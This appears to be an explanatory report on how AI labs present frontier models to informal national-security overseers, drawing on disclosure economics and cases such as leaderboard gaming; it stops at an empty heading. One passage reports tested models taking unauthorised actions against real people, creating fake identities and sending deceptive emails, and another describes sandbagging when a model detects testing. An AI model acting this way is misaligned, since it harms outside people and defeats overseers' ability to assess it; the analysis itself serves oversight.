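# How AI labs present their models to informal national-security overseers, and how selective presentation can be detected

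## Who oversees AI labs for national security, and what do they see?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The few companies that build them are known as labs. In the United States, the leading labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, Microsoft and xAI also build large models. Governments watch the labs for national security reasons, because a model that can find software flaws will help attackers as well as defenders, and because some models may help people make biological or chemical weapons.

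Most of the officials who oversee AI labs for national security in Washington and London have no statutory authority to do so. An informal overseer is an official or body that reviews AI models without legal power to demand access, set conditions or punish a misleading account. Informal overseers learn about a new model when the lab briefs them, shows it to them or lets them test it. The lab therefore supplies much of the evidence on which they judge a model it wants to release. How worrying this is depends a good deal on the form the evidence takes.

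### Four levels of evidence

Evidence about a model can reach an official in four forms, which differ mainly in who does the choosing.

| Level | What the overseer gets | What the lab chooses | What the overseer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | An account of the model by lab staff, spoken or written | The findings, the figures, the comparisons, the timing | The questions |
| Demonstration | A showing of the model at work, live or on video | The model version, the tasks, the runs | Whom to send, what to ask for next |
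| Test access | Use of the model for the overseer's own tests | The version, the dates, the tools and limits around the model | The tasks, the number of runs, the scoring |
| Inspection of weights and records | The model itself, with the lab's logs, internal test results and earlier versions | What it wrote down and kept in the first place | Which files to open, which versions to compare |

Weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Someone who has them can run the model, compare it with another copy or train it further.

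Suppose a lab's model succeeds in 6 of 50 attempts at a break-in exercise. In a briefing, staff can truthfully say that the model usually fails. In a demonstration, they can show one of the 44 real failures. An official with test access who runs the same exercise 20 times has about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.88²⁰) of seeing at least one break-in, assuming the same 12 per cent success rate. An official who can open the lab's records can find all six break-ins without running any tests.

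The 92 per cent figure holds only if the official gets as much out of the model as the lab did, and even a tester depends on the lab for that. Nguyen points out in *The AI Security Executive Order Is Finally Here* that a model can look unremarkable in isolated testing but may become a powerful cyber tool once someone connects it to an autonomous pipeline with access to real infrastructure. Finding the prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation. The lab's engineers have usually had longer to do it, and a government tester with a few weeks starts from whatever they pass on.

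### CAISI and its agreements

In the US government, a small office inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does much of the technical testing. The office signed its agreements with the labs as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but has since changed its name. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The office's current official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists voluntary agreements with developers among its tasks, along with unclassified evaluations focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

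CAISI, referred to here by its older initials, has agreements with five labs. It announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Those with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and continue under updated memoranda, according to a spokesperson cited in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST's May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Labs frequently provide versions with reduced safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from using an ability it has). Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

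This is test access, and on paper it is quite generous. The 40 evaluations are harder to judge because NIST did not break the figure down by lab or say how long or thorough each one was.

Within days of the May announcement, CAISI deleted it from its website at the White House's request, according to Gold's CNN report *'It feels like early COVID'*, which drew on interviews with current and former officials. The White House also told CAISI to step back and stop communicating with the public, and even meetings with other agencies became off limits. In June the administration directed CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The White House removed one director in April after four days, and his successor resigned after a few months. By November the head of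 NIST was also acting director, and CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House, two former officials told the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Before the pause in publication, others who had to judge a lab's account, such as a White House aide or a member of Congress, could compare its briefing with a public CAISI report. The two exceptions since then both concern Chinese models, not those of American labs. CAISI's page carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out in June, and a letter from Representative Ro Khanna to the Commerce Department (Khanna, 2026) cites a July evaluation of Kimi K3 that CAISI carried out with its British counterpart.

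### Executive Order 14409 and the secret framework

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

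In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a lab can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to select the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners, so its access may end well before the public launch. A document that preceded the order had allowed up to 90 days, which technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought was too long, CIO Dive reported.

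Under Section 3(c) of the order, none of this may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A commentary in Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without citing an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress.

The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities. As the order is worded, it would not cover a model that had alarming biology capabilities but was mediocre at hacking, though CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps: a major developer may decline to take part, officials may define the criteria for covered models narrowly, or 30 days may be too short to find a problem.

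On 3 August the White House announced that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the text on 10 September, according to CBS News. In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Around the start of November the administration declined to give a nonprofit key documents about the framework, despite an agreement reached after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

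The public therefore knows about the contents only from people who attended meetings or heard about them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. The framework reportedly applies to state-of-the-art closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps to itself) that pose a national-security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined "state of the art" or "national-security risk". Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible and to leave out early checkpoints (versions saved partway through training). A mixed group of administration officials conducts the review. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company's own employees have only limited access.

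If those reports are right, reviewers get something close to the product that customers will use, which is what they need to judge a launch. They do not get earlier versions, which could show how an ability grew or whether it shrank shortly before submission. The order does not give officials a right to a lab's training records or internal test results, and the reports do not mention one. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating labs may face more probing questions about such things, but each lab can choose how fully to answer.

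Some observers doubt that checking safety was ever the main purpose. A Semafor column argued that the guidelines are really useful for giving the government early knowledge of what is coming, which has strategic value for cyber offence and defence. It also argued that few people expect anyone to certify a model as safe. An overseer with that aim wants to know the most a model can do, and may care less whether its safeguards will hold after public release.

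### The White House and Congress

Senior officials often decide with less evidence than the testers have. Chris Fall, then director of CAISI, was reportedly briefed on the technical capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills, and his office seems to have tested the model days before the government forced it offline in June. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that those evaluations had little influence on the decision, and describes a contest among advisers, cabinet members and business leaders with access to the president. Senior officials who do not directly oversee AI testing usually get their evidence from conversations. One of them, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, was the contact when Amazon raised concerns about Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

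In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, with Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A month earlier, Trump had asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor their compliance.

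Congress has less direct access. Committees can issue subpoenas, but members mostly rely on hearings, letters and voluntary briefings from companies and agencies. Khanna had to write to the Commerce Department in August to ask about CAISI, and several senators have sent the administration a letter asking for basic information about the August framework.

### The British comparison

The UK AI Security Institute does similar work with more money and people than CAISI, which has roughly 30 employees. The Associated Press reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the institute's budget. Transformer reports that the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratios differ because Transformer also counts a year's share of a two-year, $10 million loan as part of CAISI's funding.

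The institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it publishes findings, some of them awkward for the labs. During cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, its testers gave models internet access and turned off key cyber safeguards. Nolan reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 then took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake GitHub identities and sent deceptive emails to software maintainers. The institute does not fully understand why they left the test environment for real targets. No lab would have included this behaviour in a demonstration, and the institute found it because its testers chose the set-up.

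Transformer also notes that the labs' published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Mythos's public counterpart, Fable, list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is limited evidence of the two bodies' relative skill, because the labs wrote those reports and CAISI could not publish its own.

British access depended on the US government as well as on the labs. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, but reversed itself in October, according to a Telegraph story carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

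### What "informal" leaves out

Under these federal arrangements, a lab has no duty to tell the government that a model exists, hand it over before release, supply a particular version, keep records of its tests, or correct an account that later proves wrong. The Biden administration had imposed a narrower duty, requiring AI companies to submit their safety tests to the government, but Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office in 2025. Any promises the labs have made to CAISI since then are voluntary.

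The powers that would match those duties are missing too. CAISI cannot demand documents, choose which checkpoint to test or delay a release until its results are ready. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the labs is legally obliged to listen to it, though bills in Congress would at least write its role into law. Labs face no penalty simply for giving a one-sided account. General criminal law forbids knowingly lying to federal officials about anything that matters to their work, but a lab can mislead them without saying anything false.

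Even so, informal oversight can force a lab to withdraw models, as Anthropic had to do with Mythos and Fable when the Commerce Department applied export controls to them on 12 June 2026. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the decision was not based on a formal testing process or agreed threshold. Amazon's report of a way around the models' safeguards apparently triggered it.

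Less than two weeks later, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, which relied on a source familiar with the matter, called it the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. The source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", but the company complied. The limited preview began on 26 June, and the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

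So a request without legal force held back a major product for twelve days. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* attributes this to the threat made plain by the Anthropic case, since a framework is voluntary in name only when the government punishes a company that displeases it. The timing supports that reading, but the threat is probably not the only reason, because according to the Axios source OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic lost its models. A lab may also cooperate because it wants government customers or shares the worry. Whatever the reason, courts have nothing to strike down when a company agrees to a request, so the limits on mandatory licensing offer less protection than they appear to.

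It is less clear what the officials had seen by then. OpenAI stated that it had previewed its plans and the models' capabilities to the government, which could mean a briefing, a demonstration or both. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model, so some testing was evidently under way or expected. The pressure in June affected the release date, but nothing in the accounts suggests that officials used it to obtain better evidence, such as internal test results or earlier checkpoints.

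### What a lab does and what a model does

An overseer in this position can come to think too well of a model in several ways. One is selective presentation, which means showing only some of the evidence, all of it true, and leaving the viewer with a more favourable belief than the full evidence supports. The lab that shows one of its 44 failed break-ins but doesn't mention the six successful ones is doing this. It need not be very deliberate, since staff who believe their model is safe will naturally choose the examples that convinced them.

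Window-dressing is a temporary change that a firm makes before an examination and reverses afterward. A lab would be window-dressing if it tightened its filters for the 30 days of a government review and loosened them after launch. Everything the reviewers saw would be accurate on the day they saw it. In selective presentation, by contrast, the lab leaves the model unchanged and chooses which evidence to show.

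Labs do both of these things, whereas sandbagging is when a model performs below its ability on a test. A developer could cause sandbagging deliberately, by training the model to fail certain questions. It could also happen without anyone intending it, for instance if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

These cases need different remedies. Access to the records is a strong check against a lab that picks its evidence, because the files include the runs it left out. If the lab trained its model to fail, an inspector may also be able to tell from the training records. But if the model underperformed in the lab's own tests too, staff will brief officials in good faith with figures that are too low, and an inspector checking the files will find the same figures. A poor score on an official's own test could have any of these causes, or the tester may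 simply have lacked the right tools.

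## When does a lab gain from showing a safer picture than the truth?

A lab that wants to release a model has a reason to make it look safe. But a basic result in the economics of disclosure is that, under certain conditions, a firm gains nothing by hiding bad evidence, because its audience notices what is missing and assumes the worst.

### Why hiding evidence can fail

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number in a box and cannot lie about it, but may be vague. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to print the true number.

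Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved much the same for a salesman and a buyer, and named a regulated firm facing its regulator as another case. Economists call the process unravelling. To see it at work on AI, suppose that models have safety scores from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and that officials can check any score a lab hands over. At first only labs scoring 90 or more disclose. The silent labs then average 45, so a lab with a 60 does better to disclose too. Once every lab above 45 has done so, the silent ones average 22.5, and the better half of them have a reason to disclose in turn. In the end only a lab with a score of zero has nothing to gain. (The steps are those of an example about students' grades by Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.)

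The result depends mainly on two conditions. Grossman limits it to claims that a third party can easily check, such as the number of oranges in a box, and excludes claims like "this will make you happy". A lab's statement that its model failed in 44 of 50 runs might qualify if there are logs, but the statement that the model is safe does not. Milgrom adds that the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which an official cannot do without access to the lab's records.

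### How bad evidence stays hidden

Unravelling stops when silence has an innocent explanation. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers keep quiet even when disclosure would not hurt future earnings. In the theory that Smith works through, the manager may have no information and cannot prove having none.

If one lab in four has never run the safety test, then in equilibrium, where no lab gains by changing course alone, every tested lab that scores below 33 stays silent. Out of twelve labs, three have no result and three are hiding a bad one. The untested models would average 50 and the hidden ones average about 17, so officials who reason correctly assume a score of 33 for all six. This makes the hidden models look about twice as safe as they are, and the untested ones look less safe than they are. The effect shrinks slowly as the share of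 untested labs falls. Even if only one lab in a hundred had no result, labs scoring below 9 could still hide their results.

In Dye's theory, chance determines whether the manager has information, but a lab can choose to stay uninformed by not running a test whose result it would rather not have. Washington's informal arrangements do not prevent this.

A need for secrecy has a similar effect. In a 1983 model by Verrecchia, which Smith also sets out, disclosure harms whoever discloses, for instance because competitors learn from it. If that harm is equivalent to 10 points in the example above, all labs below 20 stay silent. AI labs have trade secrets, so officials can't treat every refusal to share training details as an admission that something is wrong.

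Officials also have limited time. Milgrom modelled a buyer who can take in only some of a salesman's facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact he heard, but he cannot tell how much worse it is. Officials watching a demonstration are in the same position, even when they know that the lab chose the runs.

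Real audiences are often less wary. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender could disclose or withhold information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not seen, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, so they had good reason to withhold bad news. A government briefing is quite different from an experimental game, and officials presumably know that labs have something to sell. But officials see few models a year and may never learn what a lab left out, so they may get little of the feedback that made receivers more sceptical.

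### Claims that nobody can check

Much of a private briefing consists of judgements, such as "we are confident in our safeguards". *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies messages that a sender can choose freely whatever the truth, which economists call cheap talk. It finds that a sender whose interests differ from the listener's ends up reporting only a broad range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the listener gains more when the two sides' interests are closer.

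Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100. Officials match their response to the danger they expect, while the lab wants a response suited to a model 10 points less dangerous. The lab can then credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 70. Officials who hear "low" assume 35, the middle of that range, and officials who hear "high" assume 85. A lab whose model is exactly at 70 wants them to act as if it were at 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85, so it has no reason to prefer either word. If the lab wants a response 25 points too mild, it can convey nothing. A lab that always wants the mildest possible response can't convey anything either, because every such lab would make whatever claim calmed officials most.

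Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the extremes, where cheap talk can reveal everything if the two sides have common interests but reveals nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and checkable evidence as two ends of a continuum. A briefing to federal officials falls between them, since a knowing lie about an important fact can be a crime but an optimistic judgement is not.

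### A test designed by the lab

A lab that designs the test can gain even when officials see every result, understand the lab's motives and reason perfectly. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate and a judge who sees the full outcome. The numbers in their example also apply to a lab and an overseer.

Suppose officials accept a release if the chance that the model is safe is at least 50 per cent. Before any test they put the chance at 30 per cent, so without evidence they would refuse. A test that reveals the truth would pass 30 models in 100. The lab instead designs a test that passes every safe model and 3 in 7 of the unsafe ones. Of 100 models, all 30 safe ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half of the 60 that pass are safe, which just meets the officials' standard, so they accept all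 60.

It is reasonable for the officials to accept these models, because they know the test is lenient and correct for it. But they are right about only 70 models in 100 (the 30 safe ones they accept and the 40 unsafe ones they refuse). They would also have been right about 70 if they had seen no test and refused every model. The lab has doubled its releases, but the test has not improved the officials' decisions on average.

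A stricter standard changes this quickly, because the lab must make its test more honest to get any model through.

| Chance of safety that officials require | Unsafe models that pass, out of 70 | Models released, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 60 |
| 75% | 10 | 40 |
| 90% | about 3 | about 33 |
| 100% | 0 | 30 |

The result assumes that the lab and the officials start with the same beliefs, that the lab does not already know whether the model is safe, and that the officials know how the test works. Most importantly, it assumes that the lab commits to the test in advance and cannot distort or conceal the result. If the lab could secretly report failures as passes, a pass would mean nothing and the officials would go back to refusing everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow think commitment is realistic where the sponsor must register a study beforehand, as with clinical trials, or where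 the audience watches the test itself. An AI lab that publishes its test plan before training finishes comes fairly close to this commitment, though it may keep some freedom to choose the prompts, tools and model version.

Less commitment does not help the lab. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating gives the sender more, so the lab cannot do better than 60 per cent if the officials are rational. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes the commitment assumption: the body issuing the report is sometimes under the sender's influence and then releases whatever message the sender likes. In the AI example, management might sometimes overrule the lab's test team and declare a pass. If the chance of this is at most 3 in 7, the lab can still reach 60 per cent by making the underlying test stricter. If the chance is higher, even a perfect test cannot make a pass meet the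 officials' standard, and they accept nothing. A lab that wants officials to believe its results therefore has a selfish reason to keep its testers independent.

Officials can also run their own test. A pass on the lab's test leaves them exactly undecided, so even a little extra evidence improves their decisions if the lab did not expect it. A lab that expects the government's test can loosen its own. Suppose everyone knows that the government's test catches half of all unsafe models and never fails a safe one. The lab then loosens its test so that 6 in 7 unsafe models pass. The government catches half of those, and 60 in 100 models get through both tests, the same number as before. When the lab adapts this way, officials gain only if their test catches more than 4 in 7 unsafe models. A government test therefore does more good when the lab cannot predict how strong it will be.

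The lab gains from blurring the test, so that unsafe models are bundled with safe ones, partly because officials make a yes-or-no decision with a cut-off at 50 per cent confidence. If they instead let a model reach more customers in direct proportion to their confidence in it, blurring the test could not raise the lab's average reach, because good and bad results would cancel out.

Kamenica and Gentzkow mention a remedy in a footnote. If the audience can also commit in advance to choosing the sender's worst outcome whenever any doubt remains, the sender reveals everything. An overseer using this remedy would have to refuse every model whose safety the evidence did not settle, including many that are probably safe. Even an overseer with the legal power to do that would be tempted to relent when a promising model was 95 per cent likely to be harmless.

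### Effort goes to what officials measure

A lab can distort the picture through the work it chooses to do, even if it hides nothing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models workers who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure well. The workers earn a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured result. If the burden on workers depends only on their total effort, a higher rate for one task draws effort away from the others.

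Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication in favour of the basic skills on the exam. The analysis partly supports the critics. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the incentive on the measurable one should be, and sometimes a fixed wage is best. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 passed answers from a statewide test to her pupils to improve her own rating. Teachers who drill their classes for the exam without cheating are responding to the same reward.

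Suppose that officials judge a lab by how often its model refuses a familiar set of dangerous requests. The lab benefits greatly from passing quickly, so its safety staff spend more time on those refusals and less on other work, such as protecting the weights from theft or studying how the model behaves over long tasks. The refusal rate improves, but officials who take it as a sign of general safety will be more wrong than before, because the improvement came partly from taking time away from other safety work.

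How much preparing for official tests takes away from long-term safety research depends on whether the two compete for the same people. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and a lab could keep its long-term safety researchers out of test preparation. Officials do not set anyone's pay inside a lab, so they cannot order such a split, but they can give less weight to any one score. The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 does nearly the opposite, because it makes a model's status depend only on its cyber abilities.

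### When a lab gains by looking dangerous

The same lab may want an audience to think its model is more dangerous than it is, because evidence of danger is often also evidence of capability. A model that can break into a well-defended network alarms some officials but appeals to others. Investors, customers and engineers looking for a job may also take a warning about a model as a sign that the lab is ahead of its competitors.

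Contracts are the clearest case. Suppose a defence agency will buy a model if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the model can find serious software flaws, and its initial estimate is 30 per cent. The persuasion example then works in reverse. The lab designs a trial that every capable model and 3 in 7 of the others will pass, so the agency buys 60 per cent of the time.

A lab may also hope that fear will lead to rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. A $10 million licensing test would take 0.1 per cent of annual revenue from a lab that earns $10 billion a year, and 20 per cent from a start-up that earns $50 million. Stricter rules may also delay the large lab's products, so it gains only if the protection from competitors is worth more than the cost of the test and any delay.

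It is less clear whether exaggeration would work on a careful politician. Kamenica and Gentzkow analyse a lobbyist who commissions a study to influence a policy that should match the facts. The lobbyist's preferred policy depends partly on the facts and partly on a fixed bias. The lobbyist does best to commission a fully revealing study if the facts have more weight, and no study if the bias has more weight. A slanted study doesn't help in either case. They conclude that slanted studies probably exist because the audience is not fully rational, because the sponsor can distort results afterwards, or because the pay-offs differ from those in their example. A lab that exaggerates danger to win regulation depends on similar weaknesses in its audience.

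Exaggerating a model's ability is in one respect riskier than understating it, because officials can ask the lab to repeat a claimed attack on a network of their choosing. Failed attempts can never quite prove that a model is incapable of an attack. Exaggeration is therefore safest where nobody can run a test, as with forecasts about next year's models or claims about what a foreign competitor is about to build. Labs can make such claims whether or not they are true, so officials should discount them for the same reasons as vague reassurance. Some of the people who make them will be sincere, but officials cannot tell which ones from whether a claim makes AI sound more or less capable.

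In private briefings, a lab can stress its model's power to a defence buyer and the model's limits to the officials who might restrict it. In a public report, it has to give both the same account.

A lab may also withhold its most impressive results when the same audience can either reward or restrict it. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news makes another party more likely to take an action that harms the firm. In some equilibria, the firm discloses only moderate news. The White House's request to restrict GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability gives labs a reason to do the same. They may want a new model to look better than the last one, but not so good that the government intervenes.

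### What holds a lab back

Grossman studied a seller who would never meet the buyer again, because such a seller has the greatest incentive to mislead. But AI labs meet the same agencies with every major model. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises Klein and Leffler's standard argument about reputation, which is that sellers keep quality high to protect future profits when they expect prices above their costs.

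Suppose a misleading account earns a lab $100 million by getting a model out early. If officials find out, their distrust costs the lab $30 million a year from then on, which is worth $270 million today if the lab values each year at 90 per cent of the one before. The lab then does better by being honest only if the chance of discovery is above 37 per cent. A lab that thinks the next year will decide the race cares less about later years, so it takes a higher chance of discovery to deter it. Turnover among officials, as at CAISI, also weakens deterrence, because a new director may not know which labs were candid with the last one.

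Repeated dealings do not guarantee full candour, even when both sides value them. *Relational Communication* (Kolotilin and Li, 2019) models a sender and a receiver who deal with each other repeatedly and can make voluntary payments. An equilibrium with full revelation always exists. But if the receiver's decisions respond very strongly to information, both do better with reports that group some cases together, particularly the extreme ones, where the receiver is most tempted to break their informal agreement. Officials who pull a model from the market at the first alarming report may therefore get fewer precise reports of alarming findings.

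Staff inside the lab are another check, because they may know what officials did not see. If each person who knows has a 2 per cent chance of speaking out, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 10 per cent with five people and 64 per cent with fifty. This check is strongest against schemes that involve many people, such as training a model to fail a test. It is much weaker against selective presentation, where a few people choose the slides and every slide is true. Most employees would not see anything to report, and those who own shares in the lab have a financial interest in a smooth launch.

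A lab also risks being found out after release, when customers and outside researchers try the model. Officials can use this risk by asking for a guarantee, such as a promise to withdraw a feature if anyone finds an ability that the lab had told them was absent. Grossman showed that when quality is hard to describe but breakdowns are easy to observe, buyers can draw conclusions from a seller's refusal to offer a full warranty. The guarantee would be worth less for a catastrophe that no lab could pay for, and worth nothing for a model that the lab uses only internally, since outsiders never get to try it.

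In a later paper on the sale of firms, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye found that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know the facts already. Companies also disclose more bad news than simple theories of withholding predict. Smith cites an estimate by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that these theories cannot explain how often managers forecast bad results, and suggests that managers may fear lawsuits or want to seem forthcoming. Labs also want to seem forthcoming, but they have less reason to fear lawsuits, because shareholders can sue managers, while an informal overseer cannot penalize a lab for a one-sided briefing.

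### When each incentive dominates

A lab gains most from understating danger when it controls the test, the decision is all or nothing, and officials are inclined to hold the model back but could still change their minds. If officials already expect to let the model through, a misleading test doesn't help the lab and an informative one can only hurt it, so the lab will prefer to show them as little as possible. The lab has more reason to mislead officials or withhold information when the launch is worth a lot and they would find out late, if at all.

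A lab has more to gain from exaggerating its model's capabilities when its audience is buying, investing or writing rules for the whole industry, and when nobody can yet test the claim. It has less to gain when the officials it is briefing can restrict the model, unless it can convince them that the danger comes from other people having such capabilities.

A lab does best by being candid if officials can check the evidence and whether it is complete, expect to deal with the lab again, and treat an unexplained gap in the evidence as bad news. A lab whose model is plainly safe also has good reason to be candid, because full evidence distinguishes its model from less safe ones.

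Some agencies create both incentives at once. The NSA judges which models count as covered, and it may well also want strong cyber tools for its own work. A lab that briefs the NSA therefore has reason to present its model as powerful when the agency uses it but well guarded when anyone else does.

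## What does the record show about how AI labs present their models?

An incentive to mislead doesn't prove that any lab has misled anyone. The public evidence is strongest where outsiders could check a lab's presentation against the model itself or independent data, and those were mostly presentations to customers and the public. The evidence is weaker for presentations to a lab's own board, and weakest for presentations to national-security officials, who usually meet the labs in private.

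### The public and customers

Google launched its Gemini models in December 2023 with a six-minute video. A person draws a duck, moves cups about and makes hand gestures, while Gemini seems to watch and reply aloud in real time. That month, a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that the company had prompted the model with written text and still frames from the footage. In the video, Gemini recognises a game of rock, paper, scissors from the gestures. According to Google's blog post on how it made the video, the model had received all three gestures together, with a hint that they were a game.

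A note under the video disclosed that Google had cut delays and shortened answers, but did not mention the still frames or written prompts. Google replied that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video showed what products built on Gemini could be like. Viewers saw real answers but got a false idea of how the model had produced them, which they could correct only because Google had published the prompts elsewhere.

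The evidence on test scores is more systematic. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to score and rank models, and its ranking is very influential in the industry and the press. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The researchers also collected 5,800 random contests between January and March 2025 to see which labs were testing unreleased models under false names. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks. A lab could see the scores of all its private variants and choose to publish only the best one.

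The best of many scores is usually too high, even if all the variants are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. If every score has a margin of error of about 20 points, the best of 27 identical models will score about 20 points above its true level on average. Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site with their own models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

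Arena disputed the size of the effect. It pointed out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error, and that the gains in the paper's simulation depended on an arbitrary choice of how widely scores vary. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for that simulation, reporting a gain of 100 points from 10 variants in one place and 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena estimated that the gain was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrank to nothing as new votes came in. Arena added that any provider could test privately, and that Cohere, a model developer that employs most of the paper's authors, had tested more unreleased models that year than OpenAI or xAI.

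Arena is probably right that new votes remove the luck. But the lab still gains from picking the version that Arena's voters like most out of 27 that really differ, and new votes don't reveal the other 26 scores. If the lab then sells the version it picked, customers at least get the model with the high score. That didn't happen with Llama 4, because Meta entered an "experimental" version that it had customised to please human voters and offered a different one for download. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer.

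Labs also receive data from Arena that they can use to prepare their models for it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they raised the share of Arena conversations in a training mix from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI model, so the result does not show that a lab would gain as much on the live site. But the experiment still shows that a lab can raise a score a great deal without improving the model much in general.

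Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. A lab that wants a score published just before launch must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model if it finds a difference. Labs can still test several variants privately and withdraw any they like. Arena did not adopt the paper's main recommendation, to publish every score.

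### A lab's own board

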